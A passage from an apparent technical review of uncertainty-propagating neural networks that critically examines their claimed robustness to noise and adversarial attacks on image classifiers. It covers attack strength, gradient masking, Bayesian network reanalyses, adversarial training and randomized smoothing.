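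That method is related to distribution propagation, but each neuron chooses at random between its usual activation function and a second one instead of carrying a mean and a variance. The user averages five passes through the network. With the pair of functions used for CIFAR-10, the random choice adds a variance of at most 0.019 to a neuron's output for any given pre-activation, however noisy the image is. The spread of the five predictions therefore doesn't estimate the effect of a known input noise. The comparison didn't include a noise-augmented network, and Sarhangzadeh and colleagues report three random seeds in the main text but one in the supplement.

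### Deeper networks and a repeated attack

Dera and colleagues also trained an 18-layer ResNet and a network with ten convolutional layers. They attacked both networks with targeted FGSM and with targeted PGD of up to 40 steps. The table gives the results at the largest perturbation, ε = 0.033.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten layers, sigma points | 91.7% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
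| Ten layers, linearised | 91.8% | 70.6% | 69.7% |
| Ten layers, MC dropout | 91.7% | 56.9% | 42.9% |
| ResNet, propagating | 90.0% | 79.1% | 69.8% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 91.1% | 47.5% | 13.8% |

The propagating ResNet was 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean inputs but 56 points more accurate under PGD. Its implementation passes the covariance through each residual block unchanged, so the gain doesn't depend on accurate propagation through the blocks.

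Repeating the attack changed the ordinary ResNet's accuracy a lot but barely changed that of the ten-layer propagating networks. One possible reason is the step size, which Dera and colleagues set to 1. If this is in the same units as ε, each step is about thirty times the largest change allowed to a pixel. The projection then puts every pixel with a nonzero gradient at one of its two extreme values, so the attack can't make small corrections.

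They also generated attack images against an ordinarily trained network of the same design and tested the propagating networks on them. These transferred attacks did less damage. At the largest PGD perturbation, accuracy was 88.6% with sigma points, 88.5% with linearisation and 79.3% for the ResNet. Dera and colleagues cite the weaker effect of transferred attacks as evidence against gradient masking.

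### Radar images and brain scans

The next test used radar images of farmland in Flevoland, the Netherlands, and of an area around Oberpfaffenhofen, Germany. The networks classified patches of 8 × 8 pixels by the type of land at the centre, with 15 classes for Flevoland and three for Oberpfaffenhofen. The baseline was an ordinary network with the same two convolutional layers.

| Radar test | Sigma points | Linearised | Ordinary network |
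|---|---|---|---|
| Flevoland, clean | 96.7% | 96.5% | 96.2% |
| Flevoland, Gaussian deviation 0.3 | 78.1% | 77.8% | 69.9% |
| Flevoland, attack with ε = 0.1 | 61.8% | 56.1% | 47.4% |
| Oberpfaffenhofen, clean | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| Oberpfaffenhofen, attack with ε = 0.033 | 68.7% | 67.7% | 59.3% |

These gains, between 8 and 14 points, are much smaller than the gains under attack on MNIST. Under the weakest attack on Oberpfaffenhofen, linearisation gave almost no gain, with 89.7% accuracy compared with 89.5%.

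The radar tests are weak evidence of how accurate the networks would be on images of new places, because Dera and colleagues drew the training and test patches from the same image. For Flevoland, the 27,000 training patches have a combined area more than twice that of the whole image, so most test patches must overlap with training patches. This affects all the networks equally, so the ranking may still hold, but the accuracies are probably too high.

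For brain tumours, the score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. A perfect match scores 1. The random noise and the attack both had a nominal size of 0.017.

In outlining the whole tumour, the ordinary network scored 0.78 on clean scans, 0.67 under random noise and 0.43 under attack. The sigma-point network scored 0.85, 0.83 and 0.82, and the linearised one 0.81, 0.81 and 0.77. Both propagating networks were therefore better even on clean scans, especially for the tumour core, where the clean scores were 0.82 with sigma points, 0.75 with linearisation and 0.65 for the ordinary network. Their lead under noise partly reflects this better fit to clean scans, so the drop from each network's own clean score is a fairer measure of robustness. For the whole tumour, the drop under attack was 0.35 for the ordinary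 network and 0.03 to 0.04 for the propagating ones.

As in the digit tests, Dera and colleagues do not report how many runs they did for the deeper networks, the radar images or the scans, and none of these tests included noise augmentation.

### Does the output variance warn of trouble?

Dera and colleagues argue that a propagating network can also signal when its input is noisy or under attack, because its output variance rises. When there was little noise, the average variance on MNIST was about 2.4 with linearisation and 1.8 with sigma points. It exceeded 5 under strong attacks and reached 7 under very heavy Gaussian noise. At the same signal-to-noise ratio, it rose faster under attack than under random noise. CIFAR-10 showed the same trend.

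All these averages are above the limit of 0.25 for a probability, so they can work only as a relative warning score.

Carannante and colleagues print the complete output for three images of a 2, so readers can see where the rise comes from. The linearised softmax introduces the factor p²(1 − p)² described earlier, where p is the probability of the predicted class. Dividing the reported variance by this factor gives the variance of the gap between that class's logit and a weighted average of the other logits.

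| Image of a 2 | Predicted digit | Probability | Reported variance | Variance of the logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0.998 | 0.0013 | About 500 |
| Gaussian noise | 2 | 0.983 | 0.046 | About 170 |
| Attack | 3 | 0.820 | 6.8 | About 310 |

The reported variance is more than 5,000 times as large for the attacked image as for the clean one, but the variance of the logit gap is smaller. The whole increase comes from the factor p²(1 − p)². An ordinary softmax output would provide the same warning by falling from 0.998 to 0.820. Three images are too few to be conclusive, but they show that output variance can rise without an increase in the propagated uncertainty.

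Output covariances may help distinguish a targeted attack from random noise. When Dera and colleagues averaged these covariances over all 10,000 MNIST test images, an attack aimed at the digit 3 produced high covariances between 3 and every other class, while random noise raised the covariances without a clear pattern. They suggest using this difference to detect attacks, but they don't report how many attacks such a detector would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm. Covariances averaged over 10,000 attacked images are also much easier to interpret than those from a single image.

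### Gains measured in folds of noise augmentation

Alfadly and colleagues, who train on the loss of the expected output, compared their method with noise augmentation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used LeNet and the larger AlexNet, and tested only Gaussian noise.

Their robustness score is the share of test images for which noise leaves the network's answer unchanged, whether that answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't measure accuracy. They take 30 noise levels evenly spaced from 0 to 0.5, draw one noise sample for each image at each level, and scale the sample to the typical length for that level. They then average the score over all levels, including level 0, where the answer can't change.

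A network that gives every image the same label would get a robustness score of 100%. Alfadly and colleagues therefore compare only networks with nearly the same clean accuracy as an ordinary one, and for each method they pick the network with the highest robustness score. For LeNet, the permitted loss in clean accuracy was zero on MNIST, 0.39 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 points on CIFAR-100. For AlexNet, the networks trained with their method were within 1.68 points of the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and within 4.83 points on CIFAR-100, which is a considerable loss.

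A network matches 21-fold augmentation if it scores the same as the best qualifying network trained with 21 times as much data. The abstract reports gains equal to 3- to 21-fold augmentation. With LeNet, the method matched 21-fold augmentation on MNIST, scored about twice as high as the best augmented network on CIFAR-10, and scored around 5% higher on CIFAR-100. With AlexNet, it improved robustness by 15% on CIFAR-10, doing better than 11-fold augmentation, and by about 25% on CIFAR-100, doing better than 6-fold augmentation.

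This unit measures computation saved, so matching 21 folds is only a small gain in robustness if going from 2 to 21 folds hardly changes the score.

The comparison also favours the new method. For each dataset, Alfadly and colleagues trained 20 LeNet networks with augmentation, using four amounts of augmentation at five noise levels. For their own method they list seven weightings and nine noise levels, or 63 combinations. The best of 63 networks will tend to beat the best of 20 even if the two methods are equally good. They also chose the winners by their results on the test images, which makes the winning scores higher than they would be on new data. They report 60 augmentation experiments, exactly one run for each setting.

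The noise augmentation may have been poorly tuned. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the best qualifying augmented network was less robust than the ordinary one, whereas Ford and colleagues found that noise augmentation clearly increased the noise that CIFAR-10 networks could tolerate. Alfadly and colleagues suggest that the weighting between clean and noisy images could explain their result. Their study is the only one in this group that tests the right baseline, noise augmentation, but it doesn't establish that their method beats a well-tuned version of it.

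### The pairwise loss under PGD

Petersen and colleagues tested linearisation with their pairwise loss. Their MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with 64 and 128 channels, and an output layer. They averaged the results over three runs. The baselines were an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy and diagonal moment matching with the Dirichlet loss of Gast and Roth. Noise augmentation was not among the baselines.

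Under PGD with a limit of 16/255, or about 0.063 per pixel, the network that propagated full covariances kept 85% accuracy, and the ordinary network kept 14%. Diagonal moment matching with the Dirichlet loss gave no gain. Gast and Roth reported that this combination was more robust under FGSM, but the two tests differ in both network and attack.

The 85% isn't comparable with the 83% that Carannante and colleagues report. Their attack moved each pixel about three times as far but took only one step towards a fixed target, while PGD takes many steps towards any misclassification.

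Petersen and colleagues attacked their own networks using gradients of the pairwise loss and of cross-entropy, and they report the results of the more damaging attack. They also count an attack as successful if the gradient is zero for any pixel. This rule is strict towards their own method, but it may also have lowered the ordinary network's score. When a network is very confident, its cross-entropy can be so close to zero that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The image then counts as an error even if no attack has changed the network's answer, so part of the gap between 14% and 85% could come from the rule.

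The random-noise test added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the test images and clipped the result to the valid range. Standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.75 were also tested. Networks trained with propagation and a pairwise loss were substantially more accurate than the ordinary network across training noise levels spanning four to six powers of ten. It is surprising that the gain persisted when the training noise differed so much from the test noise. The pairwise loss itself may account for part of the gain. Training with the same loss and a fixed output variance would test this.

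With diagonal propagation, networks resisted attacks only if they had trained with a rather large input deviation, but they resisted random noise if that deviation was rather small. The best results against attacks and random noise therefore come from different networks, and a user who expects both would have to compromise.

On CIFAR-10, the paper uses attack limits of 3/255 and 4/255 and gives the results only as plots, again averaged over three runs. The plots cover diagonal Gaussian propagation and Cauchy propagation, but not the full covariances that did best on MNIST. The paper describes clean accuracy as competitive with that of cross-entropy training and sometimes better. It also acknowledges that its networks are less robust than those produced by methods designed for robustness, such as adversarial training.

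### Patients during and after the pandemic

*Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (Epifano, Glass and colleagues, 2023) tested a propagating network on data that changed naturally, with no added noise. The study trained an ordinary network and one with variational density propagation to predict whether intensive-care patients would die, using 12 measurements such as age and blood lactate. Both networks had three hidden layers and were trained on nearly 200,000 records from two public databases.

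In tenfold cross-validation, which trains ten times and tests on a different tenth of the data each time, both networks were 77% accurate, so propagation did not reduce accuracy on familiar data. The researchers then put both networks into a phone app for clinicians. They collected data on 59 patients during the COVID-19 surge of 2021 and on 25 in 2023, and knew the outcome for 43 of them. These patients were very different from those in the training data, of whom 8% had died. In the 2021 group 80% died, and in the 2023 group 36% did.

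| Accuracy | Clinician | Ordinary network | Propagating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 2023 | 83% | 75% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 84% | 90% |

The combined difference of six points is two or three patients. If two equally good networks disagreed about three patients, there would be a 25% chance that one of them was right about all three. The figures for 2023 also don't fit the stated number of patients, since no whole number of correct predictions out of 22 gives 83% or 75%.

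The ordinary network did better on another measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Over both periods, it was 0.93 for the ordinary network and 0.90 for the propagating one. Since the ordinary network ranked the patients slightly better, its lower accuracy must come from the risk threshold above which it predicted death.

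That line depends on how Epifano and colleagues compensated for the small share of deaths in the training data. They gave deaths more weight in the ordinary network's loss but discarded some survivors' records when training the propagating network. The networks also differed in size and length of training. The researchers attribute the good results partly to the rebalancing of deaths and survivors.

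The confidence scores, derived from the output variance, give some evidence that propagation was useful. The scores for the 2021 patients differed significantly from those in the training data and were lower on average, whereas the scores for 2023 did not differ significantly. Two blood measurements, lactate and albumin, followed the same pattern. The network was therefore less confident about the group that least resembled its training data. However, each group had about 20 patients, so the test could easily have missed a real difference in 2023.

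## Whether the adversarial gains survive stronger attacks

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, because it may have missed an error within the allowed distance. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on the accuracy the network would keep against the best possible attacker. The high figures for propagating networks depend on how thoroughly the attacks searched.

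### What a convincing test requires

Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the network and all its weights. Such an attacker should take many steps, restart from several random points, and count an image as misclassified if any attempt succeeds. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) ran PGD with both 20 and 100 steps to check whether the search was long enough. Their main test was AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks with no settings to tune.

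The attack also needs a loss that suits the network. A thorough attacker either tries every wrong class as a target or counts any misclassification as a success, rather than aiming at a single class.

If the network is random, the attacker has to fool its average prediction. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) recommends averaging the predictions first and then computing the loss, instead of averaging the gradients of separate losses. Suppose three sampled networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. Their average is 0.60, so the average prediction is still correct. With cross-entropy, averaging the separate gradients puts 83% of the weight on the network that the attack has already fooled. The gradient for the average prediction puts 5% on that network and the other 95% on the two it hasn't fooled.

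Some attacks don't use the network's gradients. They rely on its outputs alone or transfer images computed against another network. Because these attackers have less information, they should do less damage than attackers who use the gradients. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes the opposite result as a strong sign that a defence is masking its gradients.

Feng and colleagues also advise increasing the allowed perturbation until the network fails. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every pixel can change by 0.5, an attacker can turn all images into the same grey square, so no network can do better than guessing. Measured accuracy above chance at that limit means the attack isn't working.

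### How a saturated softmax hides errors

The softmax is saturated when it gives one class a probability of almost 1. For two classes, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the gap between the logits has size 1/(1 + exp(gap)), which is about 0.12 for a gap of 2 and 0.000000002 for a gap of 20. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it still works when the gradient is very small.

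Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the network's predictions, but it turns a gap of 2 into 200 and shrinks the derivative to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The number format that most networks use can't store positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged. Measured accuracy under attack can then rise almost to clean accuracy, even though the same perturbations would still fool the network. An attacker can undo this effect, called gradient masking, by dividing the logits by 100, or by increasing the rival class's logit relative to the correct class's instead of increasing the cross-entropy.

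Random restarts don't help here, because the softmax is saturated all around the image. They help when the gradient vanishes only at the image itself, as in the earlier example where the gap is 2 − 8u² after a step of length u. The slope is zero at u = 0 but −1.6 at u = 0.1, so an attack started there can follow the slope to the error at u = 0.5.

Saturation is one of several ways to hide gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also lists operations with no usable derivative, randomness in the network or its input, and long chains of computation in which gradients explode or vanish.

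### Defences that later failed

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. The designers of all nine claimed their defences resisted attackers with full knowledge of the network, but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on hiding gradients, and Athalye's team developed attacks to get around each way of hiding them.

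Researchers responded by testing new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, but these tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more published defences, although the researchers who proposed them had tried to use adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot be automated, so AutoAttack is a minimum standard, and passing it does not prove that a defence is robust.

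In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examine a checklist of five common warning signs of hidden gradients and argue that a defence can show none of them and still hide its gradients. They are especially concerned about defences that inject random noise into the network.

### The dispute over Bayesian networks

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, gave a theoretical reason to expect random weights to help. They consider very large networks trained to convergence on unlimited data, and they argue in three steps:

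1. All such networks agree on the data manifold, the set of inputs that the data can produce, but they can differ elsewhere.
2. The loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, so it can't rise along it. Any remaining gradient points away from the manifold, towards inputs that never occur in the data.
3. For every network with such a gradient, another network fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. If the prior favours neither, both have the same posterior weight and their gradients cancel.

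The average gradient at almost every data point is therefore zero. Carbone and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks can't work in this limit. They acknowledge that real networks only approximate it, and that the proof needs the true posterior and assumes a uniform prior. They still expect considerable protection in practice.

Even if the average gradient is exactly zero at the data points, there can be errors nearby. Suppose two equally likely networks have logit gaps of 1 + 4u − 8u² and 1 − 4u − 8u² after a step of length u. Their gradients cancel at u = 0. At u = 0.5 the gaps are 1 and −3, so the average probability of the correct class is 0.39 and the prediction is wrong. An attack that starts slightly away from the image finds this error because the gradients no longer cancel there.

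Carbone and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with variational inference and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that approaches the exact posterior, and the results seemed to support the theory. A longer follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), made similar claims. Feng and colleagues then examined the public code and repeated the tests.

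| MNIST accuracy | Clean | FGSM | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, original report | – | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| HMC, repeated test | 95.9% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Variational, original report | – | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Variational, repeated test | 97.4% | 51.5% | 0.1% |

In the original figures, PGD did slightly less damage than FGSM, which was suspicious because PGD repeats the same kind of step. Feng and colleagues found three causes: the attack averaged gradients instead of predictions, the logits were so large that many gradients became exactly zero, and the code applied the softmax twice. With ten classes, a second softmax keeps the computed loss between 1.46 and 2.46 whatever the network predicts, which distorts the gradient. After they corrected the code and rescaled the logits, PGD broke the networks almost completely.

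They also trained new networks with four Bayesian methods. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, a ResNet-18 trained with Bayes by Backprop kept 37.2% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 24.0% for one with ordinary training. That 13-point gain almost disappeared under 40-step PGD, a stronger attack, where the figures were 5.3% and 4.7%. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, a small convolutional network kept 0.6% accuracy with HMC and 1.1% with ordinary training. There was no significant difference at smaller limits either.

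Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theorem, but their results show that the networks people train in practice don't get useful protection from it. Other positive reports used weaker tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) found a significant gain against transferred attacks, in which the attack images are computed on an ordinary network. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) still relied on FGSM to test robustness on CIFAR-10.

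A Bayesian posterior can be useful if the training loss accounts for attacks. For linear regression, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) replaces the usual likelihood with an adversarial one, and the resulting posterior is consistently more robust than the ordinary posterior. Both models have random weights, so the gain must come from the changed likelihood.

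### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Bayesian networks might still flag attacked images as uncertain. In 2018, Smith and Gal reported that uncertainty about the weights helped detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found that the code for that study also applied the softmax twice, cropped the noisy images incorrectly and let information leak between test images through batch normalisation. After they fixed these errors, detection was no better than chance.

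They then designed a two-stage attack. The first forty PGD steps cause a wrong answer, and forty more lower the network's uncertainty about it. In their test, half the images are clean and half are attacked, and the network withholds its least certain answers. Averaged over all levels of withholding, a perfect detector would reach 87.5% accuracy, random withholding 50%, and the worst possible detector 12.5%. On MNIST, Bayes by Backprop scored 35% under ordinary PGD and 20% under the two-stage attack, so it was generally more certain about attacked images than clean ones. HMC did better on MNIST, at 60%, but reached only 41% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

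Dera and colleagues see a warning in the rising output variance of their propagating networks, but their attacks tried to cause errors, not to keep the variance low. In an example from Carannante and colleagues, an attacked image of a 2 had a reported variance of 6.8, and the network gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.82. If the attacker raised that probability to 0.99 and the variance of the logits stayed the same, the linearised softmax would reduce the reported variance by a factor of about 220, to 0.03. That is below the 0.046 reported for a harmless noisy image.

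### What adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training is a baseline for these claims. Sournac and colleagues used several versions of it to train a large residual network on CIFAR-10, then attacked each trained network with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives averages over three training runs. IKL-AT is a version from 2024, and EV-AT is the version Sournac and colleagues developed.

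| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 54.7% | 51.6% |
| The same with AutoAugment | 84.9% | 59.4% | 50.7% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 59.6% | 56.2% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 59.0% | 55.4% |

After years of work, the best of these networks still misclassify over 40% of images under attack. They also lose accuracy on clean images, on which Feng and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 reached 93.5%.

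The second row shows that 20 steps of PGD can overstate robustness. AutoAugment, a set of image transformations that enlarges the training data, raised accuracy under PGD by almost 5 points but lowered it by 1 point under AutoAttack. The apparent gain came from errors that PGD missed.

EV-AT is related to distribution propagation because, like the method of Gast and Roth, it outputs a Dirichlet distribution. Training uses an attack to search for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, and the loss penalises that change. When Sournac and colleagues removed this penalty, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 56.2% to 1.0% in one configuration, and clean accuracy fell to 39.3%. The Dirichlet output alone therefore provided almost no robustness. This is consistent with Petersen and colleagues' finding that moment matching with a Dirichlet loss gave no gain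 under PGD.

Adversarial training doesn't make a network's uncertainty reliable either. One network was trained with TRADES-AWP, a strong version of adversarial training, and AugMix, another way to transform the training images. To keep its error rate at or below 5% on the images it classified, it could classify only 26% of the images attacked by AutoAttack, leaving the rest unclassified.

### The attacks in the propagation studies

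The most common limits in robustness research are 0.3 per pixel for MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.031, for CIFAR-10. The table compares them with the strongest tests of propagating networks.

| Study and dataset | Attack | Largest limit | Common limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carannante and colleagues, MNIST | One step, one target | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dera and colleagues, MNIST | One step, one target | 0.3 | 0.3 |
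| Dera and colleagues, deeper CIFAR-10 networks | Up to 40 steps, targeted | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Petersen and colleagues, MNIST | PGD, any error | 0.063 | 0.3 |
| Petersen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD, any error | 0.016 | 0.031 |

None of these tests uses an untargeted, many-step attack with the usual limit on perturbation size. Gast and Roth used the single-step attack FGSM, and Alfadly and colleagues ran no attacks.

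The MNIST results of Dera and colleagues show how much the attack matters. Under their one-step attack with a limit of 0.3, Bayes by Backprop had 16.5% accuracy. Feng and colleagues trained a different network with the same method, and its accuracy was 2.6% under FGSM and 0.6% under PGD. The sigma-point network's 66.1% accuracy is far above the baselines, but it was also measured under the weak one-step attack that Dera and colleagues used.

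On CIFAR-10, the deeper propagating networks kept about 70% accuracy under repeated targeted attacks. That is 15 points above standard adversarial training under 20-step PGD, even though the perturbation limit was slightly larger and training used no adversarial examples. No method that Sournac and colleagues tested came close. A weak attack is a more likely explanation than such a large advance, especially since the attack's steps were oversized. But the same attack reduced an ordinary ResNet to 13.8%, so it does work on ordinary networks. Either adversarial examples for the propagating networks are harder to find with this attack, or those networks have some real robustness.

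The training loss used by Dera and colleagues is one possible source of gradient masking, because its gradient is multiplied by the slope of the softmax. With two classes and a target-class probability of one in a million, a squared error on the softmax output changes by about two millionths per unit of the logit gap, whereas targeted cross-entropy changes by almost 1. If the attack used the training loss, it could have stalled on the images that the network classified most confidently.

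The linearised networks would be simple to test. Their predictions depend only on the mean weights, so an attacker can run AutoAttack on an ordinary network with those weights. The sigma-point and ensemble versions need more care, because their variances affect the means. For the ensemble version, the attacker should also average over the random samples at each activation.

The transferred attacks that Dera and colleagues ran did less damage than direct ones, so their results don't show the warning sign described in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*. This is weak reassurance, because an attack computed on another network may fail only because the two networks have different weights.

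Petersen and colleagues did more to account for gradient masking. The gradient of their pairwise loss also rounds to zero once the boundary is more than about 14 standard deviations away, which is the case for nearly every image when the training noise is a billionth. To address this, they counted zero gradients as successful attacks, and they plotted results with and without this rule. They attacked their networks using both the pairwise loss and cross-entropy, and the pairwise loss did more damage. They don't claim to match adversarial training.

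These safeguards catch gradients that are exactly zero, but not ones that point in an unhelpful direction. All the attacks were versions of PGD, and no gradient-free attack was tried. The perturbation limit of 16/255 on MNIST is also only about a fifth of the usual one. The gain from 14% to 85% is better evidence than the one-step results, but it applies only to small perturbations.

### Training against a distribution of perturbations

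Several recent methods lie between training on random noise and training on the worst perturbation. *How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (2024) draws attacks at random from a distribution that depends on the network, and so replaces the maximum in adversarial training with an average.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, October 2025) generalizes this idea. It uses an adversarial channel p(x′ | x, θ) to describe how an attacker might turn a clean input x into x′, given the weights θ, and averages the likelihood of each training label over this channel. The framework reduces to standard adversarial training when the channel always returns the worst perturbation and there is a single set of weights, and to a Bayesian form of noise augmentation when the channel adds plain Gaussian noise.

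The logarithm of the averaged likelihood is hard to optimise. Arce and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to replace it with the average log-likelihood, so training minimises the expected loss over the channel plus the usual KL penalty. The expected loss is an upper bound on the original loss, which makes it safer to minimise than a lower bound. The loss of Alfadly and colleagues is a lower bound on the expected loss under noise.

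They tested Bayesian networks on MNIST with perturbations of L2 size up to 2, which is about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly.

| Training | Clean | One-step attack | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| The same with noise added to the attacks | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture of random attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |

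The noise makes a large difference between the second and third rows, but the second row represents adversarial training poorly. That baseline was trained only on one-step attacks, while Mądry and colleagues train on PGD examples. The comparison shows that randomness improves one-step training, but not that it beats training on strong attacks.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, aim at a different goal, the probability that random noise around an image leaves its classification correct. They derive a lower bound on this probability from the KL divergence between two distributions, one concentrated near the image and the other on inputs with a high loss. Substituting their definitions gives a much simpler form:

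error rate under noise ≤ expected loss under noise / smallest loss of any misclassified input

With cross-entropy, a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the true class has a probability of at most one half. In the earlier two-class example with an expected loss of 0.356, the bound on the error rate is 51%, while the actual error rate is 16%.

Maximising their bound therefore leads to the same expected loss that noise augmentation estimates, but they estimate its gradient in a new way. Ordinary noise rarely causes an error, so they sample high-loss inputs more often and correct for this with weights proportional to exp(−c · loss), where c is a constant. With c = 1, two samples with losses of 0.5 and 3 get 92% and 8% of the weight. The correction is only approximate with a few samples, so in practice the method resembles adversarial training that gives less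 weight to the most extreme examples.

Zhang and colleagues report that it consistently improves robustness to random noise, and that the same weights can also improve this robustness for PGD-based adversarial training. But a network can score almost perfectly on robustness to random noise and still fail against an attacker, as in the earlier example of a small ball of errors near an image.

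## Training for a certified radius

A certified radius guarantees that no perturbation shorter than the radius changes a network's prediction, which testing with attacks can't prove. For large networks, the most common way to prove such a radius uses the probability that a classifier gives the same answer under Gaussian noise. Distribution propagation estimates this kind of probability, so researchers have used it to train for a larger radius.

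### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on every copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that f gives this answer on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no perturbation of L2 size below

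R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer of g. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so it turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. With p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst possible f. An attacker who shifts the image by a distance r also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the answer with probability p around the original image, the one whose probability drops most has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. This boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image, so the probability after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). This classifier fails just beyond that distance, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

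The guarantee applies to g, not f. In the earlier example of a small ball of errors near an image, the attack that fools f fails against g because hardly any noisy copies of the attacked image land in the ball. Smoothing thus turns a low error rate under random noise into protection against attacks.

A second version of the formula also uses the probability q of the runner-up class:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

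*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can give a positive radius even when p is below one half. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.26.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from up to 100,000 noisy copies and use a lower confidence bound. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ at the usual confidence level of 99.9%. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

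The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f can classify very noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5. After ordinary training, g gave a correct and certified answer for only 8.4% of images, compared with 63.4% after noise augmentation. Noise augmentation is therefore the standard baseline in this field.

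Using noise augmentation, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A perturbation of size 1.0 can change one pixel value across its full range, or 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy on clean images, from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

### Putting the radius in the loss

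Noise augmentation increases the certified radius only indirectly. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) adds the radius itself to the loss, which raises two problems.

The first problem is that a count of votes has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't change any vote. Zhai and colleagues replace the votes with softmax probabilities averaged over the noisy copies. They multiply the logits by 16 before the softmax, which makes each output close to a vote. They prove that the radius formula also holds for a classifier that averages probabilities.

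The second problem is that Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep near 1. Its slope is 2.5 at p = 0.5, 38 at p = 0.99 and about 2,500 at p = 0.9999, so maximising the radius directly makes the gradients explode. MACER therefore penalises only the shortfall from a target:

loss = −ln p + λ(σ/2) · max(0, γ − [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)])

Here p is the average probability of the true class, and q is the highest average probability among the other classes. The second term applies only to images that the smoothed network classifies correctly. Zhai and colleagues set γ to 8, which corresponds to a target radius of 4σ. They average over 16 noisy copies of each image on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

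They compare methods by average certified radius, counting the radius as zero for misclassified images. The table gives their results for σ = 0.25.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 radius | CIFAR-10 hours | ImageNet radius | ImageNet hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.416 | 1.3 | 0.470 | 54 |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 0.538 | 83 | 0.528 | 193 |
| MACER | 0.556 | 62 | 0.544 | 118 |

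MACER was faster than adversarial training, but on CIFAR-10 it took 47 times as long as noise augmentation because each pass through the data took 16 times as long and it made nearly three times as many passes.

### Replacing the noisy copies with a covariance

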